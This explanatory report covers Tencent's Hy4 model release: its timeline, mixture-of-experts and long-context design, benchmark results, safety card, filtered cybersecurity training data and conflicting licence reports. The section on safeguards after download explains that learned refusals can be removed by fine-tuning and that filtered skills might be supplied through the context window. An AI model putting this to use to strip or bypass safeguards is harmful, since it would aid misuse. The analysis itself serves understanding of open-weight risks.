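# The release of Tencent's Hy4 model weights and their hosting on Together AI

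## From the August preview to the November launch

Hy4 is a large language model from Tencent, the Chinese internet and games company that runs the messaging app WeChat. Tencent released an early version in August 2026 and began offering the finished model as an online service on 4 November. On Friday 20 November it put the model's weights online, so that anyone with suitable hardware could download and run Hy4, according to TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026), a news item from that day. The same day, the American cloud company Together AI began selling access to Hy4 from its own servers and reported two short tests of the model, one of reading a chart and one of writing a browser game from a single prompt.

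### Weights and the companies that run them

A trained language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that does arithmetic with them. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them over a huge amount of text until the model is good at predicting what comes next. Everything the model has learned is in the weights, so anyone with a copy can run the model without its developer, change it by training it further, and keep using it if the developer raises its prices or discontinues the product.

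Most of the strongest models are available only through their developers' servers. A customer sends text over the internet, usually through an API (an interface that lets one program call another), receives text in return and pays by volume. The developer can alter or retire the model at any time, and the customer has no copy to keep using. An open-weight model is one whose weights the public can download. Its licence may still forbid some uses, and the developer may keep the training data and training code private. Tencent and much of the press call such models "open-source", a looser use of the term than programmers are used to.

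Hy4 is easier to download than to run, because few people own machines that can handle a model that large. Third-party hosts load the weights onto their own graphics processors and sell access, usually by the amount of text processed. For customers, this feels much like using the developer's own service, but their prompts go to the host's machines, and several hosts can compete on price and speed with the same model.

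Together AI sells access to a library of open models on shared servers, sets aside dedicated machines for customers who want them, and rents out clusters of Nvidia processors. It also sells fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further for a particular job, and publishes research on making models run faster.

### Tokens, context and experts

Language models read and write in tokens, each often a word or part of a word. Prices, speeds and document lengths are measured in tokens. The context window is the most tokens a model can take into account at once, including the instructions, any attached documents, the conversation so far and the model's own output. Hy4's window is about one million tokens. That is around 750,000 English words, or several long novels, using a common rule of thumb of three quarters of a word per token.

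Hy4 is also a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model. Tencent described the design in the August preview's model card, the documentation page that accompanies the files. In the preview, each token passes through 78 layers. The first has an ordinary processing block, which uses all of its weights on every token. Each of the other 77 has 257 sub-networks, called experts. One expert processes every token. A small router scores the other 256 for each token and sends the token to the eight with the highest scores, so different tokens can go to different experts. The layer then combines the results and passes them on. Engineers do not assign subjects to the experts; any division of labour emerges in training.

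This is why an MoE model has two sizes. Hy4 preview has 770 billion parameters, or weights, but only 49 billion of them, a little over 6 percent, are active for any one token. A server must keep all 770 billion in memory because the next token may need any of the experts, but it computes with only 49 billion for each token. The cost of memory therefore depends on the total, while much of the cost of computing depends on the active count.

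A standard model compares each new token with every earlier one, which takes a great deal of computation in a long document. To reduce this work for Hy4's million-token window, Tencent borrowed a method from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. A lightweight component called the indexer first scores the earlier tokens, and the full comparison then covers only the 2,048 with the highest scores. Tencent reduced the computation further by letting layers reuse selections made by other layers.

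### The preview of 28 August

Tencent Hy, a team called Hunyuan until recently, developed the model. The team's models cover text, images, video and 3D objects, according to the software listing site Product Hunt. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, leads the work. Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Hunyuan AI Aims to Develop Bigger Next-Gen Models* reports that since Yao took charge, the team has stopped trying to climb benchmark leaderboards and prefers newer, harder tests because it considers scores on the familiar ones saturated. As a result, many of the figures Tencent has published about Hy4 come from tests that outsiders cannot easily repeat.

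Tencent released Hy4 preview and its weights on 28 August 2026, as TechNode's *Tencent open-sources Hy4 preview with 770B parameters and a 1M-token context* (2026) reported. A day later, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Hy4 Preview* that the model accepted only text. He also compared it with Hy3, Tencent's model from July. Hy3 had 295 billion parameters, 21 billion of them active, and a context window of 256,000 tokens, so Hy4 preview was more than two and a half times as large and had about four times the context. The download grew from 598 gigabytes to 1.56 terabytes.

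People who did not want to run the model themselves could use it in Tencent's apps, including WorkBuddy, an assistant for office work, and CodeBuddy, one for programmers. Developers could access it through Tencent's cloud or OpenRouter, a marketplace for many companies' models. Tencent charged $0.834 per million input tokens and $2.501 per million output tokens.

As evidence of Hy4 preview's quality, Tencent offered a blind comparison in which 163 of its own experts rated models' answers to 203 engineering tasks. Hy4 preview averaged 2.99 out of 4, against 2.92 for GLM-5.3 and 2.94 for Kimi K3, two other Chinese open-weight models. Tencent also gave percentages that correspond to these task counts: 95 wins, 26 ties and 82 losses against GLM-5.3, and 104 wins, 16 ties and 83 losses against Kimi K3. Two equally good models would produce a split at least as uneven as 95 to 82 more than a third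 of the time, and one at least as uneven as 104 to 83 about one time in seven. Tencent's description of Hy4 preview as "slightly ahead" is, if anything, generous, since the results fit equally well with the models being level.

Tencent also made the more unusual claim that the preview had contributed to its own development. It said the model had proposed changes to training methods and data, run the experiments and built on the results. Tencent said the model had also looked for bottlenecks in the software that serves it, and that its changes to that software raised throughput by 31.8 percent over the baseline. The company called this an early-stage loop of recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build better AI. It gave a figure only for throughput, which measures the model's speed rather than its intelligence.

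Tencent acknowledged that the preview was unfinished. It wrote in the model card that the model spent longer than necessary reasoning through complex tasks and tended to check its own work too much. The team wrote that "we would rather ship early and hear what breaks" and that the same approach had made Hy3 substantially better.

Both faults made the model more expensive and slower to use. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, and those steps are billed as output tokens. If the model finds the right answer and then verifies it three more times, the user pays for those checks too. Users of the preview had little control over this. Reasoning ran at a setting named "high" unless they changed it, and the only alternative in the file that Willison examined turned it off. Tencent gave no measurements for either fault, so it is hard to say how much waste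 there was.

The first of these problems persisted after the preview. In a public question-and-answer session on 21 November, after the final weights were out, a user complained that Hy4 sometimes took too long, and the team replied that overlong reasoning was a known issue. According to Yicai Global, the team said it had aimed to maximise Hy4's intelligence and that overthinking was the hardest behaviour to fix in the later stages of training.

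### The launch of 4 November

On 29 October, at Tencent's Global Digital Ecosystem Conference, senior executive vice president Dowson Tong said that Tencent would soon release two models, Hy4 and a cheaper one named Hy4 flash, and that both would understand images. Tencent also aimed to make the reasoning more efficient, according to TechNode's *Tencent says upcoming Hy4 and Hy4 flash models will support visual understanding* (2026).

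Hy4 launched six days later, on Wednesday 4 November, only as a service. Unlike the preview, it could take in images and operate a computer. Image input let it read charts and documents and reason across several pictures. It could operate a computer through both typed commands and a graphical interface, and was specially trained to use Blender (a 3D graphics program) and CAD software for technical drawing. TechNode's *Tencent launches Hy4 with vision and computer-use capabilities* (2026) noted that the standard price was unchanged from August, with half off in Tencent's own cloud until the end of December.

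Tencent wrote that it planned to release the weights, together with system cards (reports on a model's safety and testing), "in the coming days". Radar Digital's *Tencent Hy4* (2026) pointed out on 5 November that the announcement did not confirm whether all of the preview's specifications still held, and that the licence for the final files was also unconfirmed. TechNode's report on 20 November confirmed that the size was unchanged, at 770 billion parameters with 49 billion active.

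The language model was no bigger than the preview's. Tencent attributed the gains to more pre-training, in which a model learns from raw text, and more post-training, in which it learns to follow instructions and carry out tasks. It reported better instruction following, better use of long documents, and better sustained performance on tasks with many steps, though the figures it gave are mixed.

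The clearest changes were in accuracy. Tencent said that in internal tests the rate of hallucination (false or invented statements) fell from 12.95 percent in the preview to 7.2 percent, and errors from unsupported assumptions fell from 23.1 to 5.6 percent. But Tencent did not describe the test questions, which heavily affect the hallucination rate, so the figures are more useful for comparing the two versions than for predicting how often Hy4 will be wrong for other users.

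The game-development figures are weaker evidence. Tencent reported improvements of 19.1 percent on the GameDev benchmark and 9.8 percent on GameLogic, but Dotson (2026) notes in *Tencent releases Hy4, a powerful frontier AI model* that the company did not disclose the underlying scores. If the 19.1 percent is a relative gain, it could mean a rise from 20 to about 24 or from 70 to about 83, which would indicate very different levels of ability.

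Tencent tested Hy4 most carefully on finance. Its model team and financial technology arm had 213 finance professionals, 153 of them from outside institutions, judge answers to 579 real tasks without knowing which model had produced them. Hy4 averaged 3.04 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 2.97, while Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 both averaged 2.68. This is better evidence than the August comparison because it used outside judges, but Tencent chose the tasks and had trained Hy4 on tens of thousands of tasks from the same kind of work.

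Tencent also returned to self-improvement, saying that Hy4 had worked inside an automated research system, Hyra 2.0, to optimise the pre-training infrastructure for smaller models with the same architecture. This time it gave no figure for the gain. On safety, Tencent said it had limited the cybersecurity material in the training data, which *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* (Chang, 2026) highlighted.

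### What outside testers found

By launch day, Vals AI, an independent company that evaluates language models, had tested Hy4 on its Vals Index, which measures accuracy on practical tasks. Radar Digital reported that Hy4 scored 59.35 percent and ranked 13th of 33 models. The preview had scored 53.21 percent. The biggest reported change was in command-line tasks, where the score rose from 8.08 to 39.39 percent. These results support Tencent's broad claim that the final model was better than the preview, especially at operating software.

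The Vals AI result gives less support to the claim that Hy4 leads open models. Vals AI counted Hy4 as open-weight, although its weights were not yet out, and placed it fourth in that group, behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3. Hy4 had beaten the same three models in Tencent's finance test. Both results can be true, since a model may be very good at the work its makers trained it for and ordinary elsewhere. The Vals result is the better guide to how Hy4 compares in general.

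A second outside measure followed within two days. Agent Arena, a ranking run by the evaluation platform Arena, scores models on long tasks from real users, based on task success, user satisfaction and how reliably the model uses its tools. Hy4 had a net improvement score of +5.4 percent across more than 12,000 sessions, which placed it 13th among individual models and first among Chinese ones, according to *腾讯混元Hy4拿下Arena中国模型第一，实验室排名全球第五但单模型列第13* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网). The preview had scored +1.1 percent and placed 25th. Hy4's median cost per task was $0.57, compared with about $1.47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro at its highest setting.

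Tencent's materials described Hy4 as first among open-weight models on Agent Arena, according to TechNode's *Tencent expands Hy4 inference capacity tenfold as WorkBuddy demand surges* (2026), published on 6 November, although Arena still listed Hy4 as proprietary on that date because nobody could download it. The materials also ranked Hy4 second among Chinese models, behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, but TechNode's report doesn't give the score.

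### Hy4 flash, and the wait for the flagship

Tencent released a smaller model, Hy4 flash, while developers waited for the large one. It went on sale as a service on 16 November, and its weights followed on 18 November. It has about 224 billion parameters, with around 12 billion active for each token, roughly a quarter as many as in Hy4. It accepts text and images, and its context window also reaches one million tokens. TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 flash model weights for local deployment* (2026) listed three downloads: the standard model, a compressed version in the one-byte number format FP8, and a base model, which has only been pre-trained and suits people who want to do the later training themselves. To address the overthinking problem, Tencent also gave flash a round of training meant to keep its reasoning short.

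| Model | Available as a service | Weights published | Parameters (total / active) | Input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4 preview | 28 August | 28 August | 770 billion / 49 billion | Text |
| Hy4 | 4 November | 20 November | 770 billion / 49 billion | Text, images, video |
| Hy4 flash | 16 November | 18 November | about 224 billion / about 12 billion | Text, images |

Tencent released the flagship's weights 16 days after launching the model. It had released the preview's weights immediately and flash's after two days. Tencent gave no reason for the 16-day gap in its launch announcement, and TechNode reported none when the files appeared.

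## What Tencent published on 20 November

The release contained three versions of Hy4. The first, the instruct model, is trained to answer questions and carry out tasks. The second is the same model in FP8, which takes half the memory of the usual two-byte format, BF16, with some loss of accuracy. The third, Hy4-base, has only been pre-trained. Tencent posted the release on GitHub, Hugging Face, ModelScope and GitCode, according to *腾讯混元Hy4正式开源，覆盖四大开源社区* (2026), a report by Ifeng's technology desk, 凤凰网科技. Hugging Face is the main international library of AI models, and ModelScope, which Alibaba runs, is its closest Chinese counterpart. GitHub and GitCode are code-hosting sites.

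The November release added a base model. In August Tencent had published only an instruct model and its FP8 version, both listed in the preview's model card, *Hy4-preview*. A base model continues whatever text it receives and makes a poor assistant, but companies and researchers can build on it without Tencent's choices about how an assistant should behave. The Chinese outlet TMTPost (钛媒体) noted in a news flash, *腾讯混元正式开源Hy4*, that Tencent had now released the weights of every language model in its Hy series so far, from Hy3 preview to Hy4 flash.

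TechNode reported that Tencent released the weights with instructions for running Hy4 on vLLM and SGLang (two open-source programs for serving language models on graphics processors), resources for fine-tuning and a safety evaluation card. Neither TechNode nor 凤凰网科技 lists the training data or the pre-training code in the release. Without those, outsiders can run Hy4 and train it further but cannot rebuild it from scratch or check what it was trained on.

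The August instructions are a fair example of such a guide. A single command downloads the FP8 model, splits it across eight graphics processors and opens an address where other programs can send requests. Requests follow the format of OpenAI's API, so developers whose software already uses it mostly have to change the address and the model's name. Other settings separate the model's reasoning and tool calls from its answer. vLLM's own recipe, *Hy4 preview*, offers a ready-made package or a build from source.

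Tencent said at the launch that it had prepared support for the model with the vLLM and SGLang communities and the company Inferact. A proposed guide to deploying the final model on Huawei's Ascend 950DT processors had appeared in a public vLLM repository on 2 November, before the weights were out, according to *腾讯Hy4开眼了！抢先实测操作微信、3D建模，价格看齐DeepSeek，昇腾生态已联动* (2026), a report and hands-on test by the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi (智东西).

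Local Model Watch, a Japanese site that tracks downloadable models, dates the Hy4-base repository 18 November in *Tencent Hy4 マルチモーダルMoEモデルの公開* (2026), two days before Tencent's announcement. The one-hour time difference between Japan and China can't explain the gap. The site's article on the smaller model, *Tencent Hy4-flashシリーズ公開* (2026), also dates the flash base repository a day before Tencent announced those weights. Most likely, the site's software records the day Tencent created each repository, and Tencent uploaded the files privately before making the repository public. The site states only that its software sets the dates and shows them in Japan time. It also lists Tencent's own licence for Hy4-base, whereas TechNode reported an Apache 2.0 licence for the flagship.

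### Layers and experts

Hy4 has a vocabulary of 120,832 tokens and converts each input token into a list of 6,144 numbers. That list passes through 78 layers in order. Each layer first runs attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a processing block, which works on each token separately. In all but the first layer, that block is the set of experts. After the last layer, the model converts the numbers into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the serving software uses those probabilities to pick the next token.

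The router that picks a token's experts is a small matrix of learned weights. Multiplying the token's 6,144 numbers by that matrix gives one score per expert. The layer then adds up the chosen experts' outputs, counting those with higher scores more heavily.

The preview's published sizes are consistent with Tencent's description of a router that picks eight of 256 experts. An expert in a model of this type normally consists of three grids of 6,144 by 2,048 weights, or about 37.75 million weights. Each token skips 248 experts in each of 77 layers, which comes to 721 billion weights (248 × 77 × 37.75 million). This matches the difference between the 770 billion total parameters and the 49 billion active ones. By the same arithmetic, the experts hold about 747 billion parameters, leaving about 23 billion for the rest of the language model, including attention.

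The final Hy4 probably has the same arrangement of experts as the preview. Local Model Watch lists it with the same total and active sizes, number of layers, width and vocabulary as the preview, but doesn't give the number of experts. The match isn't conclusive, because twice as many experts of half the size would give nearly the same total and active sizes. Tencent uses a different arrangement in Hy4 flash, where each MoE layer has 512 experts and each token uses 16 of them.

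Much of this design came from other Chinese developers. In the August card, Tencent credited DeepSeek and Zhipu's GLM models as inspirations. 虎嗅网's *Hy4，很好，很腾讯* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, traces the preview's attention method and drafting layer to DeepSeek and its reuse of selections between layers to Zhipu. It describes the links that carry information from one layer to the next as a simplified version of another DeepSeek idea. It concludes that Tencent acts as an integrator, adding its own data, its post-training and a close fit with its office products. That seems right about the architecture, though the commentary also grants that the team chose well and succeeded in training a very large model with borrowed parts, which is not easy.

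### How Hy4 reads a picture

The language model takes in lists of numbers, so a separate network of 1.23 billion parameters, the vision encoder, first converts each picture into such lists. The encoder is a vision transformer, a type of network that cuts an image into small squares, turns each square into a list of numbers and then compares the squares with one another, so that the numbers for each square also reflect what surrounds it. An adapter converts the results to the format the language model expects. The pieces of the image then sit in the same sequence as the words and, like words, take up room in the context window. Models usually treat a video as a series of still frames.

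Hy4 flash's encoder, about a third the size of Hy4's, is a modified version of SigLIP2, an openly available network from Google. The variant Tencent started from divides images of 512 by 512 pixels into 1,024 squares of 16 by 16 pixels. Tencent's changes may have altered those numbers.

Small features can get lost at this stage. Zhidongxi, which had early access to Hy4, asked it for a 3D model of Tencent's penguin mascot based on a flat picture. The penguin's left eye was a white upright oval in the picture, but in several versions Hy4 made it a black curved line. It got the eye right only after enlarging the picture four and then eight times. An eye that covers only a few squares gives the encoder little information, and enlarging the picture spreads the eye over many more. That would explain the mistake, but Hy4 may instead have got the eye right because it looked more carefully on the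 later attempts.

### Attention over a million tokens

Hy4's exact limit is 1,048,576 tokens. At that length, ordinary attention would take far more computation than the rest of the model, based on a rough count using the preview's settings. Each layer has 64 attention heads, which run in parallel and compare tokens in different ways. For each earlier token, a head uses 512 numbers twice, once to compare that token with the new one and once to blend in its information. That makes about 65,000 multiplications per earlier token in every layer. For one new token at the end of a full window, the 78 layers together would need about 5.4 trillion multiplications. Running the token through the 49 billion active weights takes about 49 billion.

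The method borrowed from DeepSeek limits the full comparison to 2,048 selected tokens, which cuts the 5.4 trillion multiplications to about 10 billion. But the indexer that selects those tokens still has to score the whole window. It does much less work per token, with 32 heads that handle 128 numbers each, or about 4,000 multiplications per earlier token. Over a million tokens and 78 layers, that still adds up to some 335 billion, nearly seven times as many as the weights require and far more than the full comparison of the selected tokens.

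IndexCache, the technique from Zhipu, reduces this computation by running the indexer in only some layers. The other layers reuse its list, since layers close to each other tend to select much the same tokens. If the indexer ran in one layer out of four, its multiplications would fall to about 84 billion. That figure is only an illustration, because Tencent gives no proportion in the August card. The count also ignores how fast the hardware performs each kind of multiplication. Still, it shows that selection alone leaves the indexer as the largest part of the computation, which is why a million-token window needs both techniques.

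This method reduces computation but not memory use, because the server has to keep a record of every earlier token in case the indexer selects it. Selecting tokens can also reduce accuracy. If the indexer skips the one sentence that matters, that layer cannot use it, so the model may miss details in a long document even if the whole document fits in its window. In Zhidongxi's penguin task, which used about 500,000 tokens of context, Hy4 kept to the original goal through six rounds of corrections. That is encouraging, but it is a single task, and keeping track of a goal is easier than finding one line in a thousand pages.

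### DFly2

Local Model Watch also lists a part named DFly2, with 3.3 billion parameters. Tencent's documentation for Hy4 flash describes a part of the same name, a built-in module for speculative decoding (凤凰网科技, *腾讯Hy4 flash正式开源*, 2026). In flash, it is a five-layer network with 0.85 billion parameters. The larger DFly2 in Hy4 presumably does the same job.

Speculative decoding makes a language model generate text faster. The model normally produces one token at a time, and for each one the processors have to read billions of weights from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. With speculative decoding, a small, fast network called the drafter guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass. It keeps the guesses before the first one it rejects and replaces that one with its own token. Done properly, this doesn't change the quality of the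 text, because the large model approves or supplies every token.

The gain depends on how often the drafter guesses right. The preview had a different drafter, a single extra layer with 10 billion parameters, of which 0.7 billion were active. Tencent's instructions set it to guess three tokens ahead, so each pass of the large model yields between one and four tokens. If each guess had an 80 percent chance of being right, the average would be almost three tokens per pass. The drafter is right more often in predictable text, such as routine code, so the speed varies with the task.

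Tencent says Hy4 flash can generate more than 150 tokens per second in internal tests. It credits the model's structure and other optimisations together, so it is unclear how much DFly2 contributes. The figure isn't much of a guide to Hy4's speed, because Hy4 uses about four times as many weights for each token.

### What the base model scored

Tencent published test results for Hy4-base in its model card, comparing it with models including DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, the base version of a large DeepSeek model. Local Model Watch republished most of the results and noted, in its article on flash, that they are Tencent's own measurements. The table shows some of them.

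| Test | Subject | Hy4-base | DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGPQA | Graduate-level questions in many fields | 62.7 | 54.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | Hard multiple-choice questions | 73.9 | 73.4 |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 57.2 | 52.1 |
| Chinese-SimpleQA | Short factual questions in Chinese | 83.9 | 76.6 |
| U-MATH | University mathematics | 71.6 | 64.8 |
| OCW Courses | University science and mathematics problems | 66.7 | 68.2 |
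| MBPP-plus | Short Python programs | 74.0 | 79.1 |
| BigCodeBench | Programs that use software libraries | 47.9 | 57.5 |
| Belebele | Reading comprehension in five languages | 95.0 | 95.2 |

Hy4-base leads DeepSeek's model on all 16 tests of knowledge and reasoning that Local Model Watch lists, but many of the margins are tiny. The half-point lead on MMLU-Pro could easily be chance, even with about 12,000 questions. So could Hy4-base's 1.5-point deficit on OCW Courses, a much smaller test. The lead of almost eight points on SuperGPQA is real, since that test has more than 26,000 questions, and the lead on SimpleQA probably is too. SimpleQA measures how many facts a model can recall without looking them up. Size seems to help there, since Hy4 flash's base model, with less than a third of the parameters, scored 37.5.

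On BigCodeBench, a coding test, Hy4-base came last of the five models in Local Model Watch's comparison, almost 11 points behind the base version of Hy4 flash and almost 12 behind that of Hy3 preview. The test has 1,140 tasks, so a gap that wide is not luck, but it would be surprising if Tencent's largest model really were so much worse at programming than its smaller ones. One possible cause is the test's format. Base models have not learned to follow instructions, so testers usually show them a few solved examples first. Hy4-base got none in this test, and a correct program in an unexpected layout can fail an automatic check. On MBPP-plus, where it saw three examples, it trailed Hy3 preview's base model by only 3.4 points. Because it still trailed, the format may not explain the whole gap.

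These results are for the base model, before the post-training that produces the assistant people use. Post-training can completely change how models rank, especially in programming, where a model can practise on tasks that a computer marks automatically. The base results matter most to someone choosing a model to train further, and if they want to build a programming tool, the results are a reason to run their own tests first.

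Tencent published separate results for the instruct model at the launch. According to Zhidongxi's summary, Hy4 beat DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and similar models on a number of public tests of programming, search and office work, but remained behind OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In its launch post, Tencent wrote that Hy4 still trailed the best closed models by a large margin, especially on Tencent's own hardest tests of mathematics, long programming projects, model development and questions about images. Tencent also reported in the post that Hy4's work on its own training software had raised throughput by 20.1 percent in a smaller model with the same architecture, a figure missing from the press release.

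### The safety card and the training data

Tencent published the safety card, which it calls a system card, on the same day as the weights. According to 凤凰网科技, the card covers how Tencent evaluated the model's safety, the results and the known risks, and is meant to help developers understand the model's limits.

Tencent had already described its main findings in words on 4 November. InternetUA's *Китайські техногіганти «роззброюють» ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on Reuters, says that Tencent's security specialists tested Hy4 and found no sign of a greater risk that people would use it to break into software or get around defences. On biology, Tencent's experts reviewed records of the model at work. They found that Hy4 had a strong grasp of basic biology but only a limited ability to turn it into a workable experiment, and that it was clearly behind the leading models at designing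 open-ended experiments. Tencent said it had not found that Hy4 made biological or chemical harm significantly easier. Tencent's own people made all these assessments, and the launch statements do not give the tasks, the success rates or the threshold for "significantly".

Tencent said it limited cybersecurity training data to "defensive" content, according to Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026). Zhidongxi reports that Tencent kept data on repairing software flaws and on writing proofs of concept, small programs that demonstrate that a flaw is real. It removed material on exploiting flaws, reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code) and penetrating systems.

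That distinction is blurry, because a proof of concept triggers the flaw it demonstrates, so an attacker who has one has less left to do. It is also unclear whether Tencent filtered only the specialised material or general web text as well, which includes many articles on hacking. And much of what makes a model useful to an attacker is ordinary software skill that also has legitimate uses, such as operating a computer through typed commands. Hy4 scored almost five times as high as the preview on command-line tasks in Vals AI's tests.

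### Safeguards after the download

A company that runs a model on its own servers can screen requests, look for patterns of abuse and close accounts. These protections do not apply to someone running a private copy of the weights, and a third-party host chooses its own rules.

The instruct model's refusals remain when others run it, because they were learned in post-training and are part of its weights. Further training can weaken or remove them, often with a modest number of examples. Hy4-base has not been through Tencent's post-training, so anyone prepared to do their own can start from it without having to remove those refusals.

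The limits on training data should be harder to get around than refusals, because switching off a refusal can't give the model a skill it never learned. Someone would have to teach it that skill, which takes suitable material, some expertise and machines large enough to train a 770-billion-parameter model. The material is the easiest of these to get, because security researchers publish a great deal about attacks for good reasons. For many purposes, a user wouldn't need to retrain the model, since several manuals on the subject fit in its million-token context window. Whether that makes up for the missing training depends on how much of the skill is knowledge and how much is practice. The data limits therefore make misuse harder, but Tencent's statements don't include enough information to estimate how much.

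Tencent's test results apply only to the model it tested. A version that someone else has trained further may behave differently, and whoever releases it would have to test it separately. If Tencent finds a dangerous fault, it can correct its own service and replace the files on Hugging Face, but it can't fix the copies that people have already downloaded.

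## The licence and what it permits

Anyone can download Hy4, but reports differ on which licence Tencent chose, and the licence determines what people may do with the model. TechNode reported on 20 November that the flagship was released under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, and linked to Tencent's GitHub page for the model. Local Model Watch lists Hy4-base under "tencent-hy-license", which it attributes to Tencent's own Hugging Face account. Apache 2.0 allows almost any use anywhere, whereas Tencent's own licences have in the past excluded everyone in the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea.

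### Which licence covers which files

TechNode and 凤凰网科技 both reported that Hy4 flash uses the Tencent Hy License. Local Model Watch lists the same licence for the flash base model and for Hy4-base. Its agreement with the other two reports on flash is a reason to trust its entry for Hy4-base too.

Both reports on Hy4 could be correct, because TechNode wrote about the flagship and Local Model Watch about the base model. But it would be odd for Tencent to restrict the base model and not the finished one, since people can train the finished model further too. Tencent may instead have put Apache 2.0 on the code and documentation on GitHub and its own licence on the weights. DeepSeek made a similar split when it released V3 in December 2024. TechNode may also have made a mistake, but it was evidently not assuming that every Hy model came under Apache, because it had named Tencent's own licence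 for flash only a day earlier.

The most likely explanation seems to be that the code and weights have different licences, because that would put Hy4 on the same terms as flash, which came out two days before. But this is a guess, and the licence of the instruct model remains uncertain. The FP8 version presumably has the same terms. Anyone with money at stake should rely on the licence file that comes with the weights they download, and keep a dated copy.

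### From Hy3 preview to Hy4

| Model | Weights published (2026) | Reported licence |
|---|---|---|
| Hy3 preview | April | Tencent HY Community License Agreement |
| Hy3 | July | Apache 2.0 |
| Hy4 preview | 28 August | Apache 2.0 |
| Hy4 flash | 18 November | Tencent Hy License |
| Hy4 | 20 November | Apache 2.0, according to TechNode |
| Hy4-base | 20 November | Tencent Hy License, according to Local Model Watch |

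Tencent's licence terms have changed direction at least twice this year. Artificial Analysis' *hy3 preview* lists a community licence for that model, and the licence excluded the EU, the UK and South Korea. Clore.ai, a marketplace for rented graphics processors, described it as "Apache-style for most uses" in its guide *Hy3 Preview (Tencent Hunyuan 3, 295B MoE)* (2026), though it also told readers to check the licence file. The description was badly misleading for readers in the excluded territories, because the licence gave them no permission to use the model.

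Tencent dropped the geographical limits in July, when it released the full Hy3 under Apache 2.0. VentureBeat's *Tencent's Apache-licensed Hy3 takes on GLM-5.2 at half the size* reported that the limits had hindered adoption and that the open-model community widely applauded the change. Tencent used Apache 2.0 again for Hy4 preview in August.

Tencent went back to its own licence for Hy4 flash. According to 凤凰网科技, the licence allows developers to deploy flash, fine-tune it and build applications. The community licences also allowed this, but only in the permitted countries, so it is unclear from the description whether the exclusions have returned. The new licence's name closely resembles that of the Hy3 preview licence, but Tencent may have changed the terms.

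### What Apache 2.0 grants

The Apache Software Foundation published the Apache 2.0 licence in 2004 with ordinary software in mind. Its copyright clause lets anyone copy, modify, publish and sell the work, anywhere in the world and without paying. The grant is irrevocable, so although Tencent could release the final model on stricter terms, Hy4 preview will stay available under Apache 2.0 to anyone who complies with the licence.

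Tencent might own patents on methods that Hy4 uses, and without permission a user could infringe them just by running the model. The patent clause in Apache 2.0 gives users a free licence to any such patents held by the contributors, meaning the people and companies who supplied the work. A user who sues anyone claiming that the work infringes a patent loses the patent licence on the day of filing but keeps the copyright licence.

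That patent protection is incomplete for Hy4. Much of the design came from DeepSeek and Zhipu, and Tencent can license only patents that it owns or has the right to license. If either company held a patent on its attention method, it could still make a claim despite Tencent's use of Apache 2.0, unless it had contributed to the release itself.

Anyone who passes the work on must include a copy of the licence, mark the files they changed, and keep the existing copyright and attribution notices, including those in any NOTICE file. They don't have to publish their changes and may license them under different terms. They may use Tencent's name and trademarks only as needed to describe where the model came from.

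Apache 2.0 provides Hy4 without a warranty. If the model gives a customer wrong advice or deletes a company's files, the company that deployed the model generally can't recover the loss from Tencent, except where the law overrides the disclaimer. A host may offer its own guarantee and charge for it, but the host alone must then cover any claims under it.

### What a Tencent licence might restrict

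The closest available guide to Tencent's own terms is the community licence that Tencent (2025) attached to Hunyuan Image 3.0, an image generator. That licence predates the Hy4 licence, so the details may differ. The Hunyuan licence opens by excluding the EU, the UK and South Korea. It also forbids using the model or its output in those places, so a company there couldn't get around the exclusion by renting a server elsewhere.

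Under the licence, anyone who uses the model, even through a hosted service, accepts its terms. Their acceptance may matter legally because it is unsettled whether copyright protects model weights, which a computer sets during training. If it doesn't, Tencent would have to rely mainly on the agreement as a contract, and a court might doubt that someone accepted a contract simply by typing into a website.

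Companies with very large audiences need separate permission from Tencent, which can refuse for any reason. Tencent's community licences usually set the limit at 100 million monthly active users across all of a company's products, counted when the model is released, although the limit is one million for some of its 3D models. At 100 million, the rule affects hardly any companies except a handful of Tencent's biggest competitors.

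The acceptable-use policy bans military use, disinformation intended to harm others, and attempts to get around the model's safeguards, among other things. It also bans high-stakes automated decisions in areas such as credit, employment and insurance. That would limit Hy4's use in finance, one of the fields Tencent trained it for. A bank could have the model draft a report on a borrower but couldn't let it decide on the loan.

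Under its community licence, Tencent also forbids using its models' output to improve any AI model except Tencent's model or its derivatives. This restricts distillation, a common method in which developers have a large model write thousands of worked answers and then train a smaller one on them. Apache 2.0 has no such rule.

The older licence has no general ban on benchmarking. Yet Local Model Watch's articles on Hy4-base and flash each have a section for measurements the site did not carry out for licence reasons. The excluded territories are unlikely to be the cause, because the site is Japanese and the older terms allow use in Japan. The Tencent Hy License may contain a new restriction on testing, or the site may avoid running models under non-standard licences.

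### Three users under each licence

Apache 2.0 would allow a German engineering firm, for example, to start running Hy4 immediately on its own machines to answer employees' questions about technical documents. The firm could also train the model on confidential documents and keep the result private. The licence's notice requirements wouldn't apply unless the firm passed the model to someone else. Other laws would still apply, including European rules on personal data and AI.

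With the territorial exclusion, the same firm would have no permission to run Hy4, however small or harmless the use. It could ask Tencent for a separate agreement or use Hy4 preview under Apache 2.0, but the preview lacks image input, which an engineering firm might well need for its drawings.

An American cloud that sells access to Hy4, as Together AI does, has few obligations under Apache 2.0. It owes Tencent no fee or share of its revenue. Its customers receive text, not the weights, so the duties that come with distribution mostly don't apply. It can also sell to customers in Europe.

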